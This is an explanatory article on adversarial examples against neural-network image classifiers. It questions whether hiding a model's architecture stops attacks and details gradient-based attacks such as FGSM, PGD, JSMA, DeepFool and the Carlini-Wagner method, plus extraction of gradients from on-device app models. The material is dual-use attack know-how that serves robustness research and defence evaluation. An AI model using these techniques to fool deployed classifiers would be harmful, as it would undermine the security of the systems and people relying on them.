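# Does hiding a neural network's architecture protect it from adversarial attacks? White-box attacks and the Carlini-Wagner evaluation of robustness

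## Adversarial examples, attacker knowledge and the argument for hiding a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too small for a person to notice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which mentions stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed limit signs and people whom a security system misidentified because of their glasses.

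The problem is older than modern neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam filters by changing a few words in an email while keeping the message readable. In 2013, according to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found an effective way to compute changes that fool neural networks. Both groups had full access to the model's design and learned parameters, which suggests keeping these secret as an obvious defence. Whether this works depends on what an attacker needs.

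### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a simple non-linear function. The network's architecture consists of its layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. The weights, which here include the offsets, are the numbers the network learns in training. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can give different answers, and a list of weights is of little use to someone who doesn't know where each number goes.

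The last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them as Z(x). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

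A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from a desired answer. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the desired class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the desired class is the one with logit 2, and about 1.41 if it is the one with logit 1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or input value increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to push the network towards a wrong answer. The exact calculation works backwards through every layer, so it uses both the architecture and the weights.

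### Adversarial examples and their size

Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, a targeted attack looks for a nearby input x′ that the network assigns to a specific wrong class the attacker chooses. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Which kind matters depends on the application. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to label a malicious program harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty varies with the target class, so Carlini and Wagner measure it for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class, and the hardest.

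The definition must include a test for whether the correct answer has stayed the same. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) use a human annotator for this. The model's label must change while the human's stays the same, and the two inputs must be close in the features that the human perceives. Nobody has a formula for those features, so most researchers measure the size of the change, or distortion, directly on the pixels, using one of three norms.

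Take a grey image of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4)

An attacker changes it to x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The differences are 0, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- L0 counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. Here it is 0.4.

Suppose the attacker instead moves every pixel by 0.25, to (0.45, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65). L0 rises to 4, L-infinity falls to 0.25, and L2 is still 0.5. A limit of 0.3 on L-infinity would allow this second change but forbid the first, while a limit of 2 on L0 would allow only the first. A claim that a model is robust therefore means very little unless it specifies a norm and a limit. The scale matters too, since some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others, like Carlini and Wagner's, use values from 0 to 1.

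Robustness is usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and distortion limit. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model. Researchers want to know how the model performs in the worst case over every permitted change, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that computing this exactly is usually intractable. They therefore run the best attacks they have. These attacks prove that a weakness exists when they succeed, but they may fail only because they are poor attacks.

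Small pixel changes are also a narrow model of what real attackers do. Someone disguising a malicious program, for instance, has to keep it working and may not care how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues concede this but argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

### What an attacker may know

"Knowing the model" can mean several things, and an attacker may have some without the others:

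- the architecture;
- the weights;
- the training data, or similar data from the same kind of source;
- the defence, if the owner has added one, and how it works;
- the model's answers to inputs that the attacker submits.

Some services return a probability for every class, others return only the predicted class, and many limit the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues treat the ability to submit queries as a capability of the attacker, separate from knowledge, but in practice attackers often gain knowledge by submitting queries.

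Their taxonomy sorts attacks into three groups. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defence. The architecture and the weights matter most for computing adversarial examples. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights.

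A black-box attacker usually knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli observe that even this attacker knows what task the model performs. If the model sorts pictures of animals, the attacker can infer that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

"Grey-box" is more ambiguous, because papers use it for attackers with very different knowledge. In the typical case that Biggio and Roli describe, the attacker knows the kind of model, and perhaps its architecture, but has neither the weights nor the training data. He can still gather similar data, train his own surrogate model and attack that in place of the target. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), the grey-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and doesn't know only that a defence transforms each image before the network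 classifies it. In *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), even the "blackbox" attacker knows the classifier and its weights, and lacks only the parameters of the defence.

These choices affect how much a result shows. Guo and colleagues report that their best defence eliminates 60% of strong grey-box attacks, but the attacker in those tests does not know about the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard success against such an attacker as a bare minimum that does not show how a defence would fare against anyone better informed. Papers also use different labels for similar situations. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) and *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) both describe defences with a public algorithm and a secret key, but the first counts an attacker without the key as white-box, while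 the second uses the term grey-box. The label is only informative alongside a statement of which part the attacker knows.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key of a network

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like. Claude Shannon shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system".

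Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as its tables, code books and machines, and not to the key. He objected that if too many people hold a system that has to stay secret, any engagement in which one of them takes part could expose it, even if none of them is a traitor. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily.

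Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, provided it behaves like a key. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about the secret by querying the system. Fresh random numbers, drawn each time the model runs, can meet these conditions. A single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one received.

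A neural network's architecture looks like a poor candidate for its key. It resembles Kerckhoffs's machines and code books more than his keys, since the engineers who build the network know it and every device that runs the network has to contain it in some form. Replacing the architecture means designing and training another network.

The weights are closer to a key, since they are numbers that retraining can replace. But retraining a large network is expensive, and the weights probably do not resist extraction. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares networks with ciphers on this point. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand an opponent who chooses the inputs and studies the outputs, even though that resistance was their main goal. The designers of neural networks aim for accuracy, so it would be surprising if their networks happened to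 resist such an opponent.

A third option is to add a small component that serves only as a secret. The block-wise defence uses a secret key to scramble each image before it reaches the network, although changing the key still requires retraining. *Sitatapatra* (2019) embeds the key in the network itself, which is intended to make adversarial examples for one copy fail on a copy with a different key. Even with this method, giving every unit of a cheap mass-market product its own key would be impractical.

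Hiding an architecture may still hinder an attacker, even if the architecture makes a bad key. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about what a designer should rely on, so it doesn't rule out this benefit.

### The argument for hiding

The case for hiding a model makes a stronger claim than that. It holds that without the architecture there is no attack at all. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. To make an adversarial example for a model, an attacker needs the gradient of that model's loss with respect to the input.
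2. Obtaining that gradient requires the model's architecture and weights.
3. An architecture that its owner hides stays hidden.
4. If clients choose their architectures independently, one client's model reveals nothing useful about another's.

The first three premises concern protecting a single model from an outsider. The fourth extends this protection to clients, the participants in a shared learning system who each hold a model. Each client knows its own model and could use it to attack the others.

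*Federated Black-Box Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes a similar argument about federated learning, in which clients train together without pooling their data. The paper presents a method that shares neither gradients nor weights, and argues that it is more resistant to known attacks because they need gradients or information about the model. This claim is about attacks on federated learning in general, and the paper doesn't claim that the method is immune to them.

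The sections that follow test the premises. Each contains a word or two on which a good deal depends.

In premise 1 the word is "needs". Many well-known attacks use the gradient, but that does not show that every attack must.

Premise 2 is true if the gradient must be calculated exactly. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models for tabular data, attributes the white-box attacker's advantage to complete access, which makes it possible to compute exact gradients. It remains open whether an approximate gradient would be enough, and whether an attacker could get one another way.

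Premise 3 is an empirical claim, not a mathematical one. It has to hold despite leaks, theft, and attackers who can observe the hardware or query the model.

Premise 4 responds to a real weakness of standard federated learning. Every client receives the whole model, as Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020) explain in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, so every client can mount a white-box attack. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) describes how a dishonest client could search its own copy for adversarial examples and then present them to the other clients, whose copies make the same mistakes. A company that sells one model to many customers faces the same problem, and *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes giving each buyer a different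 version.

Using independent architectures takes the idea further, but "nothing useful" can mean two things. If clients really do choose independently, one client's architecture reveals little or nothing about another's. The argument also requires that an adversarial example made on one client's model be no help against a different model that does the same job and may have been trained on similar data.

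## How an attacker uses a network's architecture and weights

Premise 2, that obtaining the gradient requires both the architecture and the weights, is based on how backpropagation works. Developers use this algorithm to train neural networks, and attackers can use it almost unchanged.

### From training to attack

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps by gradient descent, and backpropagation finds the direction of each step. It runs the input through the network, stores the output of every layer, and then works back from the loss one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient for the layer's output by the rate at which that output changes with the layer's input to get the gradient for the previous layer's output.

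The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that logit's class, minus 1 if the class is the desired one. If the second class is desired, the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give gradients of 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, and the backward pass starts from these. Raising the second logit or lowering the others would reduce the loss.

Training uses only the gradient for the weights, but the same calculation can be continued to get the gradient for the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this to see what a network had learned, fixing the weights and adjusting a blank image until the network gave a chosen class a high score. An attacker does much the same, but starts from a real photograph and keeps the changes small. In slides for a talk on their paper, Carlini and Wagner note that gradient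 descent trains networks very well and suggest using it to break them too.

Each type of layer has its own rule for the backward step. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, and Simonyan and colleagues show that its backward step slides the same grid, flipped. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, so it passes the gradient back only where its input was positive. The architecture determines which rules apply and in what order, and the weights are the numbers used in the calculation.

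A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show why an attacker needs both:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 2x₂)

score = 3h₁ + 4h₂

At x = (1, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 3. Small changes to the input leave h₂ at 0, so only h₁ contributes to the gradient, which is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). An attacker can lower the score by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂.

Suppose the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. If the 3 in the last line were −3, the gradient would be (−6, 3), and the attacker would have to change each pixel in the opposite direction. The attacker can't tell from the architecture alone whether to brighten or darken a pixel.

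If the attacker instead has the list 2, −1, −3, 2, 3, 4 without its layout, they might fill in the first four numbers by column rather than by row. The hidden units then become max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) and max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂), and the gradient comes out as (−4, 8), with both signs wrong.

An attacker who has a network's architecture and weights doesn't need its training data, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues point out in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They write that their attack works "solely by using knowledge of the DNN architecture", but they define "architecture" to include the weights, so the attack doesn't show that the architecture alone is enough.

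### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an offset together, and chooses class A if the total is positive and class B if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. For some input x the total is 1.0, so the model chooses A with a margin of 1.0.

The gradient of the total with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. An attacker who wants class B lowers every input that has a positive weight by e and raises every input that has a negative weight by e. Each change reduces the total by only 0.02e, but all 1,000 changes together reduce it by 20e. At e = 0.05, the total reaches the boundary between the classes.

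This change has an L2 size of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.58. The L2 size of the weights is 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.63, and the shortest distance to the boundary is the margin of 1.0 divided by that size, which is also about 1.58. This change is therefore also the smallest possible in L2, but only because all the weights are the same size. An attacker who wants to change as few inputs as possible has to change at least 50, since moving one input across its whole range lowers the margin by at most 0.02.

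Random noise moves the margin far less. If the attacker changes every input by 0.05 but tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each one, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.03. The attacker would need noise roughly 32 times as large to move it by 1.0.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the weighted sum of the inputs by εmn. This effect grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. Images have thousands of inputs, so a change too small to see can have a large effect.

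*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet accuracy was still 51%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly, partly because designers choose components like ReLU that behave linearly and make training easier. Carlini and Wagner later found supporting evidence that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

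Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that as adversarial changes get larger, their directions match the gradient at the original image less closely, and some even point against it. Treating the network as linear explains why small changes can fool it, but an attacker who computes the gradient only once may miss those changes.

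### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by L2 norm, that makes the network classify x + r as a chosen class t. Every pixel of x + r had to stay between 0 and 1.

The condition on the class is hard to handle, because a label either changes or doesn't and gives no hint of how near the boundary is. They therefore replaced it with a loss. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, the attack minimises

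c · ‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, t)

Minimising the loss moves the image towards class t, while the other term penalises the size of the change. If c is too large, the image stays close to the original and keeps its label, and if c is too small, the image changes more than necessary. So the attack solves the problem for many values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example. The attack is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that uses gradients and, in the version used here, can keep pixels within their limits.

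The attack worked on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, across several networks. For AlexNet, a large photograph classifier, they published altered images of various things, which the network labelled as ostriches. The method is slow because each value of c requires a new optimisation. It also gives only an approximate answer for neural networks, whose loss can have many separate low points. A better search may find a smaller change, so the size of the change it finds is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

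### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues gave up on the closest example in exchange for speed. Their attack fixes a limit ε on the L-infinity distortion and moves every pixel by exactly that amount:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct class and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, up or down. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it. The attack needs one backward pass.

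This is the step from the linear example, and it is the most damaging change the limit allows against a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with ε = 0.25 on a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. At the same limit, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits.

When the loss is curved, a single long step can overshoot or head in the wrong direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* on Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet's large photographs. A single step that changed each pixel by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale halved the model's accuracy, but raising that limit to 32 made little further difference.

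They fixed this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y)))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. It also keeps every pixel value valid. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of α = 1, and 20 steps for a limit of 16. They also made a targeted version that aims for the class the network rates least likely, because an untargeted attack may only cause a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the targeted version fools an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time, compared with 63–69% for the untargeted single-step attack. The difference between single-step and iterative attacks is even greater when both must reach a particular class. With random target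 classes on Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner found that the single-step attack succeeded on 2% of images and the iterative attack on 99%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, generalises the iterative attack. After each step it moves the image to the nearest permitted point, so it also works with other norms such as L2. It usually starts from a random point within the limit and may repeat the search from several such points. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a widely used attack library, describes the iterative method as PGD under L-infinity without the random start.

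PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, though they accept that their experiments can't rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

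PGD's result depends on how many steps it runs. Mądry and colleagues tested a network protected by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples made against it. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacks change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

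PGD looks for any change within a given limit that fools the network, so an attacker who wants to know how small the change could be has to run it again with different limits.

### JSMA

Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) to change as few pixels as possible, which makes it an L0 attack. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each class's score responds to each pixel. For ten classes and a 784-pixel digit, it has 7,840 entries.

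For each pixel i and target class t, the attack uses two numbers from this table:

- aᵢ, the rate at which the target's score rises as the pixel brightens;
- bᵢ, the combined rate for all the other classes.

A useful pixel has a positive aᵢ and a negative bᵢ, and the attack ranks such pixels by aᵢ · |bᵢ|. It changes the highest-ranked ones, recomputes the table, and repeats until the label changes or the number of pixels changed reaches a limit.

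Few single pixels both raise the target's score and lower the others, so the attack searches for pairs that do. In an example from the paper, brightening one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other scores at 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the other scores at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target's at 0.5. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but brightening both raises the target's score at 4.5 and lowers the others at 5.9.

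On MNIST, the attack reached its target class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each example took less than a second to generate. The changes are often easy to see, because the attack can turn a black pixel fully white.

Searching pairs also takes a lot of computation for large images. Carlini and Wagner calculate that each step on an ImageNet photograph would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations, and they count the attack as failing on every ImageNet image. Their own L0 attack succeeded on the same network every time, so these failures are not evidence that the network is robust.

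### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the smallest L2 change but avoided the slow search over c. For a linear two-class model with score f(x) and weights w, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has an exact formula:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the linear example, f(x) is 1.0 and ‖w‖₂² is 0.4, so the formula gives a change of 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 for each input, as before.

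For a neural network, DeepFool treats the score as linear around the current image, with the gradient in place of w. It takes the step given by the formula, computes a new gradient, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary of every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest one. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool then enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it.

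Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the attack with two earlier ones. The table gives the average L2 size of the change as a fraction of the image's L2 size, and the time per image.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 0.11 s | 1.0, 0.02 s | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1.1 s | 0.12, 0.18 s | 0.024, over 50 s |
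| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 0.8 s | 0.047, 0.08 s | not reported |

DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because that attack limits the L-infinity norm of the change and the table reports its L2 norm. The attack also used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so many images were changed more than necessary.

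DeepFool always takes the step that looks shortest, which its inventors say doesn't guarantee the smallest overall change. It also works only as an untargeted attack, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

### Why the architecture "does not impact" the attack

Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker with complete access to a network's architecture and weights. Their attack minimises an objective of their own design and, like the attacks above, needs only gradients, which software can compute automatically for any differentiable network. The same procedure therefore works on networks like ResNet and Inception, whose layers don't form a simple chain. They make this point in a footnote, where they write, "The network architecture does not impact our attacks." They don't mean that an attacker can do without knowing the architecture.

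A developer therefore can't prevent these attacks by choosing an unusual design. Papernot and colleagues require the network's components to be differentiable, but they point out that training by backpropagation requires this too. So an attacker who has a network trained by gradient descent can also use gradient descent to attack it.

The architecture can still affect how much an attacker has to change an input. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better on larger networks, while some small ones learned only to give the same answer to every input. These benefits come from the design, so they don't depend on keeping it secret.

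Secrecy matters because it can keep an attacker from computing the gradient. Mobile apps provide a good test, since many contain a complete model in a format that runs it but doesn't compute gradients. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, extracted 244 such models from Android apps. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them to a format that computes gradients, but the researchers built a tool that converted 92.6%. Attacks that used the converted models' own gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks that relied on surrogate models, and needed changes to the input only a hundredth as large.

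A developer can try to block the conversion. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes a way to disguise on-device models that defeated the existing conversion tools, so the fast gradient sign method, its iterative form and PGD could not run. This protection may last only until someone writes a better tool, as Zhou and colleagues did for ordinary models.

Premise 2 is therefore true of the exact gradient, but an attack can succeed with much less information. The fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the gradient's signs, and not all of these have to be right. In the linear example, an attacker who guesses 75% of the signs correctly lowers the margin by 10e instead of 20e, and reaches the boundary at e = 0.1 instead of 0.05. With 60% correct, the attacker reaches it at e = 0.25. An attacker might get the signs by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs, or by computing it on a surrogate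 model.

Mądry and colleagues tried the surrogate approach against their own adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0% when the attacker had the weights. When the attacker instead used a separately trained network with the same architecture but different weights, accuracy fell to 64.2%, a drop more than half as large.

On MNIST they also used a surrogate with a different architecture. PGD left the target with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 96.0% when the surrogate shared its architecture. With the fast gradient sign method, the surrogate with the different architecture reduced accuracy more, to 95.4% compared with 96.8%. The differences are small because this network resisted every attack well, but they provide little evidence that knowing the architecture helped.

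## The Carlini-Wagner attacks

Carlini and Wagner wanted attacks strong enough for other researchers to test defences with, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. They designed three, for the L2, L0 and L-infinity norms. Like L-BFGS, each attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it as a particular class. The main difference is the loss function, which they picked by comparing seven candidates.

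### Turning a condition into a penalty

The L2 attack starts from the same problem as L-BFGS: find the smallest change δ that makes the network classify x + δ as the target class t, with every pixel between 0 and 1. It also replaces the condition on the class with a penalty. For this, Carlini and Wagner use a function f that is zero or negative when the network chooses t, and positive otherwise. The attack then minimises

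‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

In the L-BFGS objective, c multiplied the distance. Here it multiplies the other term, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target class and less on staying close to the original.

The linear model with 1,000 inputs from the previous section shows how c works. Its total starts at 1.0 and the attacker wants to lower it to 0, so f can be the total itself, with a floor at zero. The pull of the distance term grows as the image moves away, while the pull of c · f stays constant. The two balance when each input has changed by 0.01c. With c = 4, every input moves by 0.04, the total falls only to 0.2, and the attack fails. With c = 5, every input moves by 0.05 and the total reaches the boundary, the same minimum change that DeepFool's formula gave. A larger c gives the same result, because f stays at zero beyond the boundary and moving further only adds distance.

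In a neural network, if c is too large, the first steps of gradient descent move in the direction that reduces f fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect. The search can then settle on an adversarial example that is further from the original input than necessary.

### The margin loss and κ

For f, the finished attack uses the gap between two logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

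The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes except the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives the amount by which the target trails, which is negative if the target leads. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, where κ (kappa) is a nonnegative number chosen by the attacker.

Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the attacker's target is the second class. The table shows how the loss changes as the attack alters the image.

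| Stage | Logits | Gap | f with κ = 0 | f with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After one step | 3.2, 3.4, 1.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Many steps later | 1.0, 6.0, 0.8 | −5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |

At the original image, both versions of the loss have the same gradient with respect to the logits: 1 for the first class, −1 for the second and 0 for the third. The attack lowers the first logit and raises the second, but leaves the third alone because that class isn't preventing the misclassification.

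After one step, the network already classifies the image as the second class, which is the target. With κ = 0, the loss has reached its minimum and its gradient is zero, so only the distance term still affects the image, moving it back towards the original until the target's logit is barely the highest. The attack therefore ends very close to the boundary, where the change is smallest. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than any other, which means the network gives the target at least e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of any other class.

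Carlini and Wagner set κ = 0 when they want the smallest change to the input. A higher κ requires more distortion but produces high-confidence mistakes, which are more likely to transfer to a second model.

With κ = 0, the loss is zero even when the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class. Carlini (2016) adds 0.01 to the gap in *l0_attack.py*, the published code for the L0 attack, so that the target class has to score strictly higher.

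The loss is calculated from logits rather than probabilities, so in the instructions for the *nn robust attacks* code, Carlini (2016) asks users to supply a network without its softmax layer. An attacker who could see only exact probabilities could still calculate the gap between two logits, because it equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. In the example, the first two probabilities are 0.786 and 0.175, and their logarithms differ by 1.5. However, knowing the gap doesn't give the attacker its gradient.

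### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

L-BFGS can keep each pixel within its limits, but many other optimisers can't. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways around this.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves pixels back into the valid range after each step. This can work badly with optimisers that base each step partly on earlier ones, because the correction changes the image but not the optimiser's record of those steps.

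Clipped gradient descent lets the variables leave the valid pixel range and clips them only inside f. The network receives a pixel value of 1 whether the variable is 1.2 or 1.3. The gradient of f for that pixel is therefore zero, and the optimiser gets no signal even if darkening the pixel would help.

The third method, a change of variables, replaces each pixel with a formula:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

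The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any value of wᵢ. A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, 1 gives 0.88, and 3 gives 0.998. The attack adjusts wᵢ instead of the pixel, so it doesn't have to enforce limits on pixel values. The curve gets flatter towards both ends but never becomes completely flat, so even a nearly white pixel keeps a small gradient.

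A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w. This matters for MNIST, whose digits sit on a black background. Carlini's code avoids the problem by shrinking the pixel values very slightly before converting them to w.

The complete L2 attack looks for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

### Running the search

For a given c, the attack minimises this objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. It reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, though they ran 10,000 steps to be thorough.

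To choose c, Carlini and Wagner first tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. The smallest c that worked was usually a good choice. In 70% of cases its distortion was within 5% of the best result for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

The attack finds this value by binary search, trying a smaller c after each success and a larger one after each failure. In the comparison of losses below, each search had 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. A modified copy of the code, *l2 attack*, starts with bounds of 0 and 10¹⁰ and resets Adam for each new c. It can also use the last round to rerun the optimization at the smallest c that has worked.

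Gradient descent may still get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the attack from several random starting points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step is rounding, because the attack treats pixel values as continuous but an image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. A fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects it. The L2 attack's changes are much smaller. Its average L2 distortion on ImageNet, 0.96 spread over 268,203 values, comes to a typical change of less than half a level per value, so rounding can undo the attack. When it does, a second search changes one pixel value at a time until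 the attack works again, and this repair never failed. All the success rates Carlini and Wagner report are for rounded images.

### Comparing seven losses

Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of seven losses and the three ways of limiting pixels on 1,000 random MNIST instances. The table gives the average L2 distortion for a random target class, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. "Smoothed" means a curve replaces the sharp corner where the loss reaches zero.

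| Loss | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
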